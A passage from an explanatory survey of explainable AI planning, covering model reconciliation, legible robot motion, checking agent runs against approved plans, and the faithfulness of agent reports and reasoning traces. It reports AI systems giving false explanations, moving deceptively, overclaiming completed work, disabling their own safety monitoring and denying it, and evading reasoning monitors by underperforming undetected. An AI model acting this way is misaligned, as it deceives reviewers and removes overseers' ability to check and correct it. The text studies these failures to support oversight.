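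The contrastive method works even if the planner doesn't know the reviewer's model, as long as the planner and reviewer use the same names for actions and objects. It also works when the original plan isn't optimal. On the harder test problems, many of the randomly generated questions led to a better plan than the original, because the added constraint happened to steer the planner towards it. A manager who asks about an alternative may therefore discover that her alternative is better than the original plan.

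### What the user studies measured

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation in a follow-up study that simulated a search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has data on where rubble blocks the corridors, while its human commander has an old map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans each by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve of them were told only to show that each plan worked and was optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. People can produce minimally complete explanations, but they didn't prefer them when they were free to say more.

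In the second study, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the route shown was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost five for requesting an explanation. Those who asked for explanations were right in the great majority of cases.

However, this doesn't show that the explanations would help a reviewer find mistakes. Participants were told they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, but the study contained no impossible routes. Whenever participants received a complete explanation of the robot's best route, "optimal" was the right answer, so someone who simply believed the robot would have done well. The incomplete explanations provide somewhat better evidence, because on some maps they showed only that a route would work, and participants generally recognised this. Most participants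 also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, which was reasonable because the robot was always right.

The study also tested having the robot avoid explanations by taking the route the commander expects. The robot's best routes had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain, while the expected routes needed no corrections but had a plan cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of the expected routes about a third of the time, even though these routes were optimal on their own map. The method assumes that people can work out the best route themselves, but participants couldn't always do so.

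Krarup and colleagues tested the contrastive method by having 20 people question a plan for two warehouse robots. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences and costs highlighted, and ten saw the same plans without highlighting. The table shows the results.

| | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| Average time | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |
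| Median satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |

Both groups could ask for alternatives, so the study tested the display, not the value of replanning. It also measured satisfaction, which was a poor guide in the airport study by Sreedharan and colleagues. Several participants wanted information beyond the comparison, such as the rules behind the plan and the reason for each decision.

### When the planner's model is wrong

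Model reconciliation always moves the reviewer's model towards the planner's, which is a serious problem if the reviewer is right and the planner is wrong. Suppose the reviewer is a manager whose model allows the agent to delete a backup only if it isn't under legal hold, and the planner's model has no such condition. The planner proposes to delete b502, which is under hold, so the plan doesn't work in her model. The program looks for statements in her model that the planner's doesn't contain, finds the condition about holds, and proposes removing it. This is a complete explanation by the formal definition, even though its only effect is to remove a true belief from her model.

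Such errors may become more common as language models write more of the domain models. One research question in *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey of this work, is how to make the generated models represent people's goals correctly.

The explanation can expose the planner's mistake, but only if the manager is confident of the fact in question. If she reads "deleting a backup does not require checking for a hold", she will probably object at once, whereas she might have missed b502 in a description that listed 288 names. But if the planner had relied on a retention rule that expired last year, and she had never heard of the rule, she would probably accept it and approve the $110.

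Reviewers can also correct the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the human may negotiate instead of accepting an explanation, for example to have the robot's model updated, but their algorithm doesn't include this step. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) replaces the single explanation with a dialogue in which the explainer and the human take turns, each choosing a move based on what they know. This lets the reviewer respond, but the planner's model improves only if the response can change it.

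In the contrastive method, the user may conclude that the planner's model is flawed and keep her own plan. But her constraints can only add restrictions to that model. If the model contains the expired retention rule, every alternative the planner offers will follow that rule, and the planner will keep reporting that it can't delete the payroll backups without copying them.

It would be safer to treat each correction as a disagreement that somebody has to settle using a source outside both models. For the retention rule, that source could be the company's written policy. If the planner is wrong, somebody should correct its model and have it plan again, because the old plan may no longer be valid or optimal.

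### Explanations that are false

Reconciliation requires a planner to represent what the reviewer believes, and the planner could also use that knowledge to deceive her. Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped develop the method, told ASU News in *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) that "once I have a mental model of you, I can manipulate it".

Chakraborti and Kambhampati show in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that a small change to the method lets the program lie. The original search allows only corrections that agree with the planner's own model. Without that restriction, the program can make a plan look optimal by using statements that the planner's model contradicts.

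In one example, a robot takes a long route to a swimming pool because rubble blocks the shorter ones. A true explanation has to mention rubble in two places. The robot could instead deny that a door on the direct route exists, a lie of omission because it denies part of the robot's model, or invent rubble in front of the door, a lie of commission. Either lie rules out the commander's alternative routes with one correction instead of two, so a system that selected the shortest convincing explanation would lie.

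An explanation can make a plan look optimal even when the plan isn't optimal in the planner's own model. If the agent chose the second region for no good reason, it could invent a retention rule to justify the cost. So even if an explanation makes a plan look best, that is no evidence that the explanation is true.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati reply that somebody would have to program this behaviour deliberately, except for omissions that keep an explanation short. A minimally complete explanation can leave the reviewer with other false beliefs, such as the manager's belief that archive copies last. The reply is convincing for their search program, whose algorithm allows only true statements. It is much weaker for a language model that writes explanations freely, because it has no comparable restriction.

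Some people find convenient lies acceptable. For *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2019), 147 people imagined a rescue mission in which one teammate explains a route to another with a short false statement. One group judged a human lying to a human, another a robot lying to a human, and the third a human lying to a robot. About 60% of the third group approved. When participants heard that the teammate would probably discover the lie, approval disappeared in the two groups judging lies to a human. These opinions concern an imagined rescue, where a shorter message might save time, so they give little reason to allow lies in a plan submitted for approval.

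### Explanations written by language models

A language model might be able to infer a reviewer's beliefs from how she asks a question. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives a language model the user's question and the robot's data, such as its record of nearby objects, and has it predict where the user's model of the world differs from the robot's. Nobody has to write out the user's model first, and the explanation can cover a disagreement about the present state as well as the quality of a plan.

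The prediction can be wrong. If the manager asks "why are you paying for copies?", the language model might produce an explanation of the retention rule, which she already knows, when she wants to know why the agent isn't using the archive. She can ask again if the explanation doesn't answer her question, but she may not notice if it is false. Software could reduce this risk by checking each stated fact against the planner's model before showing it to her. This would restore the restriction that Chakraborti and Kambhampati removed, but it wouldn't catch errors in the planner's model.

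*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a narrower job. One model translates the user's question into a formal query, conventional planning software computes the answer, and another model puts the answer into ordinary language. The answers describe minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though removing any one goal makes the rest achievable. For the payroll backups, the goals "delete all 22", "follow the retention rule" and "spend less than $100" form a minimal conflict. Any two can be achieved together, but deleting all 22 while following the retention rule would cost $110.

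Fouilhé and colleagues asked 131 people to plan a family's afternoon, choosing among 19 goals with 224 minimal conflicts. About half could type questions freely or pick from suggestions by a language model, and the rest chose from fixed questions and received template answers. The groups' average scores, 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, didn't differ significantly. But people who used the language models rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. They also asked half as many questions (an average of 11.4 versus 22.8), partly because a single typed question could trigger several queries.

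The system translated questions fairly reliably. It identified both the type and the subject correctly in 91 of 100 sampled questions, and most failures led to an unnecessary request for clarification or a missing call to the planning software. Users picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions. The suggestions help people who don't know what to ask, but they also influence what people ask about, so a required field for legal holds would still be useful.

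Fouilhé and colleagues didn't measure whether the final explanations were correct. The language model that writes them may select from the computed conflicts or summarise them, so it could leave out the one that matters most to the user. The planning software's original answer still contains that conflict, and an interface could let the user open that answer beside the explanation.

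## Motion that shows a robot's goal

The records manager can question a written plan before anything happens. A person working beside a robot often has no plan to read and has to work out what the robot is doing from how it moves. Roboticists have developed methods to make this easier, and planning researchers have extended these methods to plans made of separate steps.

### Legible and predictable motion

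*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but an observer can't tell at first which cup the hand is heading for. If the hand swings out to the right first, the goal becomes clear sooner, although the path is less predictable.

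The mathematical model, which Dragan and Srinivasa set out in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let ξ be a path and C(ξ) its cost, for example its length. The predictability score is exp(−C(ξ)), so cheaper paths are more predictable. An observer who has seen the hand move from its start S to its present position Q uses Bayes' rule to assign each possible goal G a probability:

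P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

- P(G) is the probability she gave the goal before the robot moved.
- C(S→Q) is the cost of the movement so far.
- V_G(Q) is the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the same for the start.
- Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

The fraction compares the most efficient route to G that begins with the observed movement against the most efficient route to G overall. If the movement would be an inefficient way to reach G, G gets a low probability.

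Legibility is the probability given to the true goal G\*, averaged over the movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G\* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the hand's position at time t, and both integrals run from 0 to T, when the movement ends. The weight f(t), for example T − t, makes early moments count more, because almost any movement reveals its goal by the end.

### Two ways to reach for a cup

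Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0) and two cups stand at (−9, 40) and (9, 40), measured in centimetres, so that each cup is 41 cm away. The observer thinks the cups are equally likely goals, and the penalty for a path is its length divided by 5 cm. The hand can reach the right-hand cup by a straight path or by an exaggerated one that goes to (15, 20) first.

When the hand on the straight path has moved 20 cm forward, it is at (4.5, 20), which is 20.50 cm from the right-hand cup and 24.13 cm from the other. Everything else in the formula is the same for both cups and cancels, so the probability of the right-hand cup is

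1 / (1 + exp(−(24.13 − 20.50)/5)) ≈ 0.67

On the exaggerated path, the hand at that moment is 20.88 cm from the right-hand cup and 31.24 cm from the other, which gives 0.89. The table also includes two other moments. If the hand moves forward at a steady speed, the weights T − t for the three moments are in the ratio 3:2:1.

| Distance forward | Weight | Belief in the right-hand cup, straight path | Belief, exaggerated path |
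|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 | 56% | 70% |
| 20 cm | 2 | 67% | 89% |
| 30 cm | 1 | 84% | 93% |
| Weighted average | | 65% | 80% |

The exaggerated path is more legible, but it is 45.9 cm long, compared with 41 cm for the straight path. Its predictability score is therefore exp(−4.9/5) ≈ 0.38 times that of the straight path.

Exaggeration doesn't always help. If the robot were reaching for a third cup between the two, swinging to either side would suggest one of the outer cups. The straight path would then be both the most legible and the most predictable.

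### Why exaggeration needs a limit

If the hand swung a full metre to the right before turning back, a real person would probably wonder whether the robot was broken. In the model, the observer's belief in the right-hand cup would be 97% at the turning point, even though the whole path would be almost five times as long as the straight one. The detour's length doesn't lower this belief because C(S→Q) is the same for both cups and cancels.

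Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem when they had a program search for the most legible path. The program could keep raising the score by making the path less and less predictable, so they added a limit, C(ξ) ≤ β, which they call a trust region because they trust the model only inside it.

To find a suitable limit, the researchers showed people a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop it once they were confident which goal it was. Seven groups saw paths with different limits, from the fully predictable path (labelled 0) up to β = 320, and gave 297 usable responses. Earlier correct answers scored higher. Every path with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly better than the predictable one, and the average score was highest at 40.

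Dragan and Srinivasa found no significant fall in scores at high limits, although they had expected one. But at a limit of 320, people either guessed very early or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path and then named the goal. They were more confident and more often correct at 40 than at 0 or 320. Those who saw the 320 path were also significantly more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither goal, a possibility not included in the model.

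The best limit will differ between scenes, and it doesn't guarantee safety. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle, the program made the goal clearer by moving the path closer to the obstacle than people would expect.

### Working beside a legible robot

The 2013 experiments by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa used three moving characters, including a dot and a two-armed robot. The results supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict, and people found it easier to infer the goal from motion with a higher legibility score. But the participants watched videos, so the results may not apply to people working with a robot.

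In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a real robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with predictable, legible and "functional" motion. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything. The main comparison used a tea order for which the possible cups stood close together.

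Participants identified the cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, the two types of motion worked equally well. The total time to complete the order didn't differ significantly, partly because some people guessed correctly but then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve participants preferred the legible motion. Functional motion did much worse, but the researchers had deliberately chosen the least legible of several functional paths, so this result reflects a bad case rather than typical performance.

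Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, although it was less efficient. Some said, incorrectly, that the predictable motion started towards the wrong cup. In an online follow-up, 16 people did not have to guess the cup, and they thought about what motion they expected before seeing either one. About 70% of their choices favoured the predictable motion. People's reports of what they would have expected therefore seem to depend on how helpful the motion was.

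People also saw intentions where there were none. The functional motion came from a partly random search, but one participant said the robot had "tricked me" and another thought it was looking for a cup.

### From movements to plans with separate steps

Researchers who study planning for whole tasks use slightly different terms. In *Explicability?* (2018), Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues call a plan explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects, and predictable if the observer can tell which of the possible plans the agent is following. The 288 backup deletions work equally well in any order, so every order is explicable, but the observer can't predict which backup the agent will delete next. Legibility still concerns the goal, and some researchers call it transparency.

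*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) combines these ideas in one model. It extends a Markov decision process, a standard model with states, actions, probabilities for the results of each action, and rewards. It adds a set of possible goals or other characteristics of the agent, a rule for how an observer's beliefs change as she watches, and a reward that depends on those beliefs. If the reward is highest when her belief about the agent's goal is correct, the agent acts legibly.

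In one example, a robot has to stack lettered blocks to spell ARMS, but an observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move is to unstack the S, which suits both words. The most legible first move is to put R on A, because RAMS then takes more work to spell than ARMS. In another example, a self-driving car brakes early to show a pedestrian that it has noticed them.

Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, like finding a STRIPS plan, when the observer is Bayesian and the number of steps is limited. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives approximate methods with guarantees. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the framework to observers who see only part of what the agent does.

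Ordinary PDDL planners can also produce legible plans. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) use one to generate up to 200 different plans for the same goal, then choose the most legible. To judge how well a goal fits the actions seen so far, they divide the lowest cost of any plan for that goal by the lowest cost of any plan for it that includes those actions. If all steps have equal cost, and the shortest plan takes ten steps but the shortest that includes the observed actions takes twelve, the ratio is 10/12, or 0.83.

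Across nine domains, choosing plans purely for legibility raised their legibility score by a factor of 1.54 on average but made them about twice as long. In the block-stacking domain they were roughly six times as long, because the agent could keep raising its score by going round in loops. As with robot motion, the remedy was to penalise inefficiency. A small penalty reduced the average length to 1.36 times the minimum, but it also cut the legibility gain to a factor of 1.16. These results come from simulated observers, so they don't show whether people would find the plans clearer.

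Recent methods often learn expressive motion from data. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and lets the user adjust how clearly they show the robot's goal. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind needed manual tuning and did not account for how ambiguous a scene was.

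*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to robots that help a person achieve their own goal. The robot's movement shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. If the robot moves towards the wrong cup, the person can correct it before it gets there.

### How far the comparison with written plans goes

Motion reveals a goal only after execution has begun. This is acceptable for a reaching arm, because a person can stop it before it touches anything, but it works badly for permanent deletions. Suppose an observer thinks the backup agent's goal is equally likely to be deleting the 288 permitted backups or deleting all 300. Every permitted deletion is an efficient step towards both goals. If each deletion counts as 1 in the formula, both goals keep the same value, and her belief stays at 50% through all 288. An agent whose goal was to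 delete all 300 could make that clear immediately by deleting b502 first, but doing so would destroy the evidence.

An observer can also infer only goals she has thought of. In the model, the probabilities of the goals on her list always add up to 100%, so if the true goal isn't on it, she can become very confident of a wrong one. A written plan can name a goal she would never have considered, although she may still overlook risks that neither she nor the planner thought of.

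A robot can use the same model to mislead. In *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa study how a robot can move to hide its goal or suggest a false one. In the cup example, a robot reaching for the right-hand cup could first move its hand to (−15, 20), which would make the observer 89% sure that it was reaching for the left-hand one. In Miura and Zilberstein's model, deception requires only a different reward, such as one that is highest when the observer mistakes a false goal for the real one. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers both clear and obscure motion with several observers.

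Legible motion works best when the observer has reason to think the robot is cooperating. If she suspects deception, she may interpret the same movement in the opposite way. A written plan can also be false, but the manager can check it against the catalogue and the register before anyone acts on it.

Words and actions can also support each other. Persiani and Hellström describe a rescue scenario in which a robot tells its commander where it is going, then takes a route that continues to make that destination clear. *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) models agents that consider the observer's beliefs when choosing both their actions and their messages.

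But once the manager has approved a written plan, she knows the goal, so predictable execution is more useful to her than legible execution. If the approved list begins with the web-server backups and the agent starts with payroll to make its purpose clearer, she will have to stop it and find out whether the plan has changed.

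## Whether AI agents do what their plans say

The manager will notice that the agent has started with the wrong group only if she is watching. Usually nobody is, so a person or a program has to compare the approved plan with a record of what the executor did. This comparison measures correspondence, which can be high even when the task fails. Correspondence is also easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether an agent's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer or action.

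Suppose the agent leaves b502 out of its list of deletions because the backup's name contains the word "legal", but explains that the register shows a legal hold, though it never opened the register. It then deletes exactly the backups on the list. Its execution matches the plan, and if the list happens to be right, the agent also succeeds. But its stated reason is unfaithful. This will matter when a backup under legal hold doesn't have "legal" in its name, because the agent could then list it for deletion.

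### Kinds of departure

Suppose the clean-up plan has four steps: (A) check the register, (B) copy the payroll backups to the second region, (C) delete the 288 listed backups, and (D) send the manager a report. The executor could depart from the plan in several ways.

| Departure | Example |
|---|---|
| Skipped step | The agent deletes the payroll backups without copying them |
| Added step | It also empties a folder that the plan doesn't mention |
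| Reordered steps | It deletes the payroll backups first and then tries to copy them |
| Substituted step | It deletes b502 instead of b417 |
| Right step, unexpected effect | It deletes b417 as planned, and later backups that depend on b417 stop working |

A list of the executor's actions would show every departure from the plan except the last. To find that one, somebody has to compare the state afterwards with the effects the plan predicted.

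An agent can have a good reason to depart from its plan and still do harm by not reporting the change. If the second region turns out to be full, the agent might sensibly copy the payroll backups to the archive instead, but the archive erases its copies after a year. Unless the agent reports the change, the manager won't know to move the copies in time and will believe that the company is following its retention rule.

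Measures of whether agents follow their plans differ in how they treat changes to the plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* scores plan adherence by comparing the agent's actions with each planned or replanned step, and separately scores whether a new plan addresses the problem that made it necessary. This helps developers find out why an agent failed. But a reviewer needs the actions compared with the plan she approved, because otherwise an agent could keep a perfect adherence score by rewriting its plan before each departure.

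### Scoring a run against its plan

Companies had this problem with human employees long before AI agents. Process mining uses the logs of a company's computer systems to study how its work gets done, and conformance checking is the part that compares those logs with the prescribed process. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes alignment as the state of the art. An alignment sets the recorded run beside the closest sequence of actions that the process allows, and marks each action as matched, skipped or added. By default, a match adds 0 to the deviation score and a skipped or added action adds 1, according to *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020).

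For the plan A, B, C, D and the run A, C, X, D, the best alignment is:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A | B | C | – | D |
| Run | A | – | C | X | D |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total cost is 2. To turn this into a score, the method divides it by the cost of the worst possible alignment, which *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) defines as the one with the highest cost. Here the worst alignment matches nothing. It treats all four planned actions as skipped and all four recorded actions as added, at a cost of 8:

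fitness = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75

The fitness would be 0.75 whether action X was refreshing the catalogue or deleting b502. The score also doesn't reflect how important the skipped step is. Skipping B means the company has lost its payroll backups without making copies, but it lowers the score no more than skipping the report does. Swapping B and C also counts as two deviations, because the method treats one of them as skipped in its planned place and added elsewhere.

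Harm is even harder to detect from the fitness score when the plan is long. Suppose an executor carries out all 288 deletions in a plan but also deletes b502. That is 1 mismatch out of a worst case of 288 + 289 = 577, so the fitness is about 0.998. If the executor deletes all twelve held backups, the fitness is still 0.98. If the log records only "delete" and not the backup's name, the executor could delete b502 instead of b417 and get a perfect score.

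The company can choose other costs. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) mentions cost functions that impose an excessive penalty for skipping a milestone, and the company could penalize harmful additions in a similar way. If deleting a held backup costs 100 and X is such a deletion, the run costs 101 out of a worst case of 107, and its fitness falls from 0.75 to about 0.06. But as with a PDDL domain, someone has to anticipate the harmful action.

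Scores from different methods aren't comparable. A simple formula in *AI Agent Systems* (2026) compares the plan and the run position by position. It gives the run A, C, X, D a score of 0.5, because only A and D are in their planned places. If an agent refreshed the catalogue and then followed the plan perfectly, every step would be one place late and the score would be zero, while alignment would count one added step.

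### How closely agents follow their plans

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents followed plans they had written themselves. The study used three models on four sets of tasks: household chores in a text-based simulation, two kinds of web browsing, and software repair. The model wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A program counted the plan as preserved if the run contained all of the plan's checkable steps in the right order.

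The agents preserved between 42% and 68% of their plans on one set of browsing tasks, depending on the model, and between 12% and 45% on the other three sets of tasks. The paper's abstract gives 22% as the lower figure, which leaves out one model's result on software repair. Agents preserved less of longer plans, as the results for household chores show.

| Model | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
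|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 24% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 50% | 5% | 0% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a longer plan offers more chances to miss a step. If Gemma had followed each step with the same independent probability, preserving half of its plans of four or five steps would mean preserving about 36% of those with six or seven. It preserved only 5%, so the extra steps alone probably don't explain its decline. DeepSeek's decline from 37% to 21% is about what the same calculation gives.

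These figures are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program's verdicts agreed only weakly with those of two human judges (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the judges agreed with each other hardly any better (0.35). Apparently, people can easily disagree about whether an agent has carried out a step written in ordinary language. The program also ignored extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent that deleted b502 along the way would have passed.

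Oota and colleagues then had software control the execution according to the type of plan, instead of just showing the plan to the model. On the household chores, the best method raised DeepSeek's success rate from 48% to 92%. However, that method carried out several candidate plans and kept the best result, which isn't possible when the plan is to delete backups permanently. When the software made the model follow one fixed plan, the success rate was only 56%. An AI judge's ratings of the plans had almost no relation to whether the tasks succeeded.

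Developers often write the plan and put it in the agent's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four older models repaired software, and most of the runs included such a plan. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and validate the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped writing the test on easy problems. Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral, followed the order closely but added steps, such as running the project's existing tests.

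Some agents also kept to their usual steps when the plan changed. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to fix the bug before writing the test, Devstral-small often wrote the test first. When the researchers deleted a phase from the plan, some agents still carried it out. Deleting a step from a plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will skip it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it clearly improved compliance for only one.

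Following the plan helped overall, but not on every problem. In runs without a plan, each model solved between 4 and 16 problems that it consistently failed to solve with the standard plan. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the model had followed the plan's instruction to write a test, but the test was incorrect, and the model kept changing its fix to satisfy it.

How closely an agent follows a procedure can differ widely from how often it gets the right answer. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls, and scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.74 for compliance but got 94% of the answers right, while Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.87 and got 43% right. Every model did worst on the rules about the overall order of the steps. A wrong order was harmless here because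 the tools did simple arithmetic, but deleting the payroll backups before copying them would be harmful.

Elkoussy and Perez also used the rules to check each call before it ran. Blocking a call that broke a rule and warning the agent improved compliance for five of the seven models, even though the call would go through if the agent repeated it. Ending the run after repeated violations worked less well, because the agent lost the chance to recover.

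Agents are much more reliable when they act soon after stating a decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) tested two models that stated a decision in a marked field and then acted. Their actions differed from their stated decisions in only 0.7% and 1.8% of cases. An earlier version of the measurement had given 26% and 22%, because the software looked for the decision in free text and often picked out an option that the model had considered and rejected. Measurement errors can therefore make agents appear to depart from their stated decisions.

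These results suggest that an agent will usually take the action it has just announced, but may depart from a plan it wrote twenty actions earlier. A script avoids this problem because the computer runs the exact text that was approved. For other plans, the executor's software should check each action against the plan before carrying it out, as the laboratory system did with its approved limits.

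Asking an agent to promise to follow the rules adds very little. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Since the promise was the same every time, it couldn't help predict when the models would break the rules.

### Reports that don't match the work

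After execution, a manager may read the agent's own report instead of the log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far such reports can be trusted. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing system, and to describe how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for any of the models to read at once. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

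The agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage (53%) or didn't disclose the gap (28%). The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Covered every file | Incomplete reviews that claimed full coverage | Incomplete reviews that left the gap out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% |
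| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% |

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. An agent could likewise miss a legal hold if it read only the first few pages of the register and reported that it had checked all 288 backups.

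The companies that make these models have found similar problems. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models, include measurements of false claims of completion by the Claude 5 family. In one card, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviours the company found in coding work.

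Reports from ordinary use are somewhat better, but still poor. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one session, an agent said its change would ensure that certain database tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same error, because the agent's new routine discarded every command it should have run.

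In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. *AgentSWE* (2026) found the same tendency in a test where agents built other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. If this holds more widely, managers can usually believe agents that admit they haven't finished, and their time is better spent checking the ones that say they have.

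Software can do much of this checking if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that gives a language model the report, the log and a list of common kinds of false claim. The average of its accuracy on faithful reports and its accuracy on unfaithful ones was 93%, about 13 percentage points higher than when the same model was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims.

The agent must not be able to tamper with the log, though. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). While working on a repair, one agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages during a search. The other was moving a program to a new version and removed its connection to the monitor to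 match a reference copy. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The second incident would have been hard to catch by comparing the agent's actions with a general plan, because removing the monitor was arguably one way to carry out a step such as "make the program match the reference". A diff of the program would have shown the removal, whereas the agent gave a false answer when asked.

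### What reasoning traces reveal

A company that reads an agent's reasoning to catch such behaviour earlier could still miss it, because the reasoning can omit something that determined the agent's answer. The best-known evidence comes from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a model had used the hint to reach its answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

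This finding undermines any claim in a plan that rests only on the agent's account of its thinking, such as "I considered the legal risks and found none". It also means that a trace with nothing alarming in it is weak evidence that the plan is safe. It doesn't show that agents ignore their plans. A model that conceals its use of a hint still gives the answer it states, and an agent can likewise carry out every step of a plan while giving the wrong reasons for it.

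Written reasoning can still affect what a model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models navigate simple grid worlds. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a model's reasoning with reasoning from another decision and forced it to choose, its action followed the transplanted text. Models also often had the right information about their situation but didn't act on it, so even an accurate account of what an agent knows may not reliably predict what it will do.

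Reasoning traces have become less revealing in at least one leading model. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra can control its reasoning text better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read this text, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's traces are often shorter, and are more often empty or nearly empty.

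OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security limits better than Sol, and that it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The improvement may well be real, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the traces, there could be fewer flags partly because the traces contain less evidence.

Defenders of monitoring reply that a trace can still be informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. In the experiments with hints, the model could copy the suggested answer without reasoning. If a model needs to write out many steps to plan a complicated act of sabotage, those steps have to appear in the trace. The model could disguise them in a private code, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra does this and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that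 need little reasoning.

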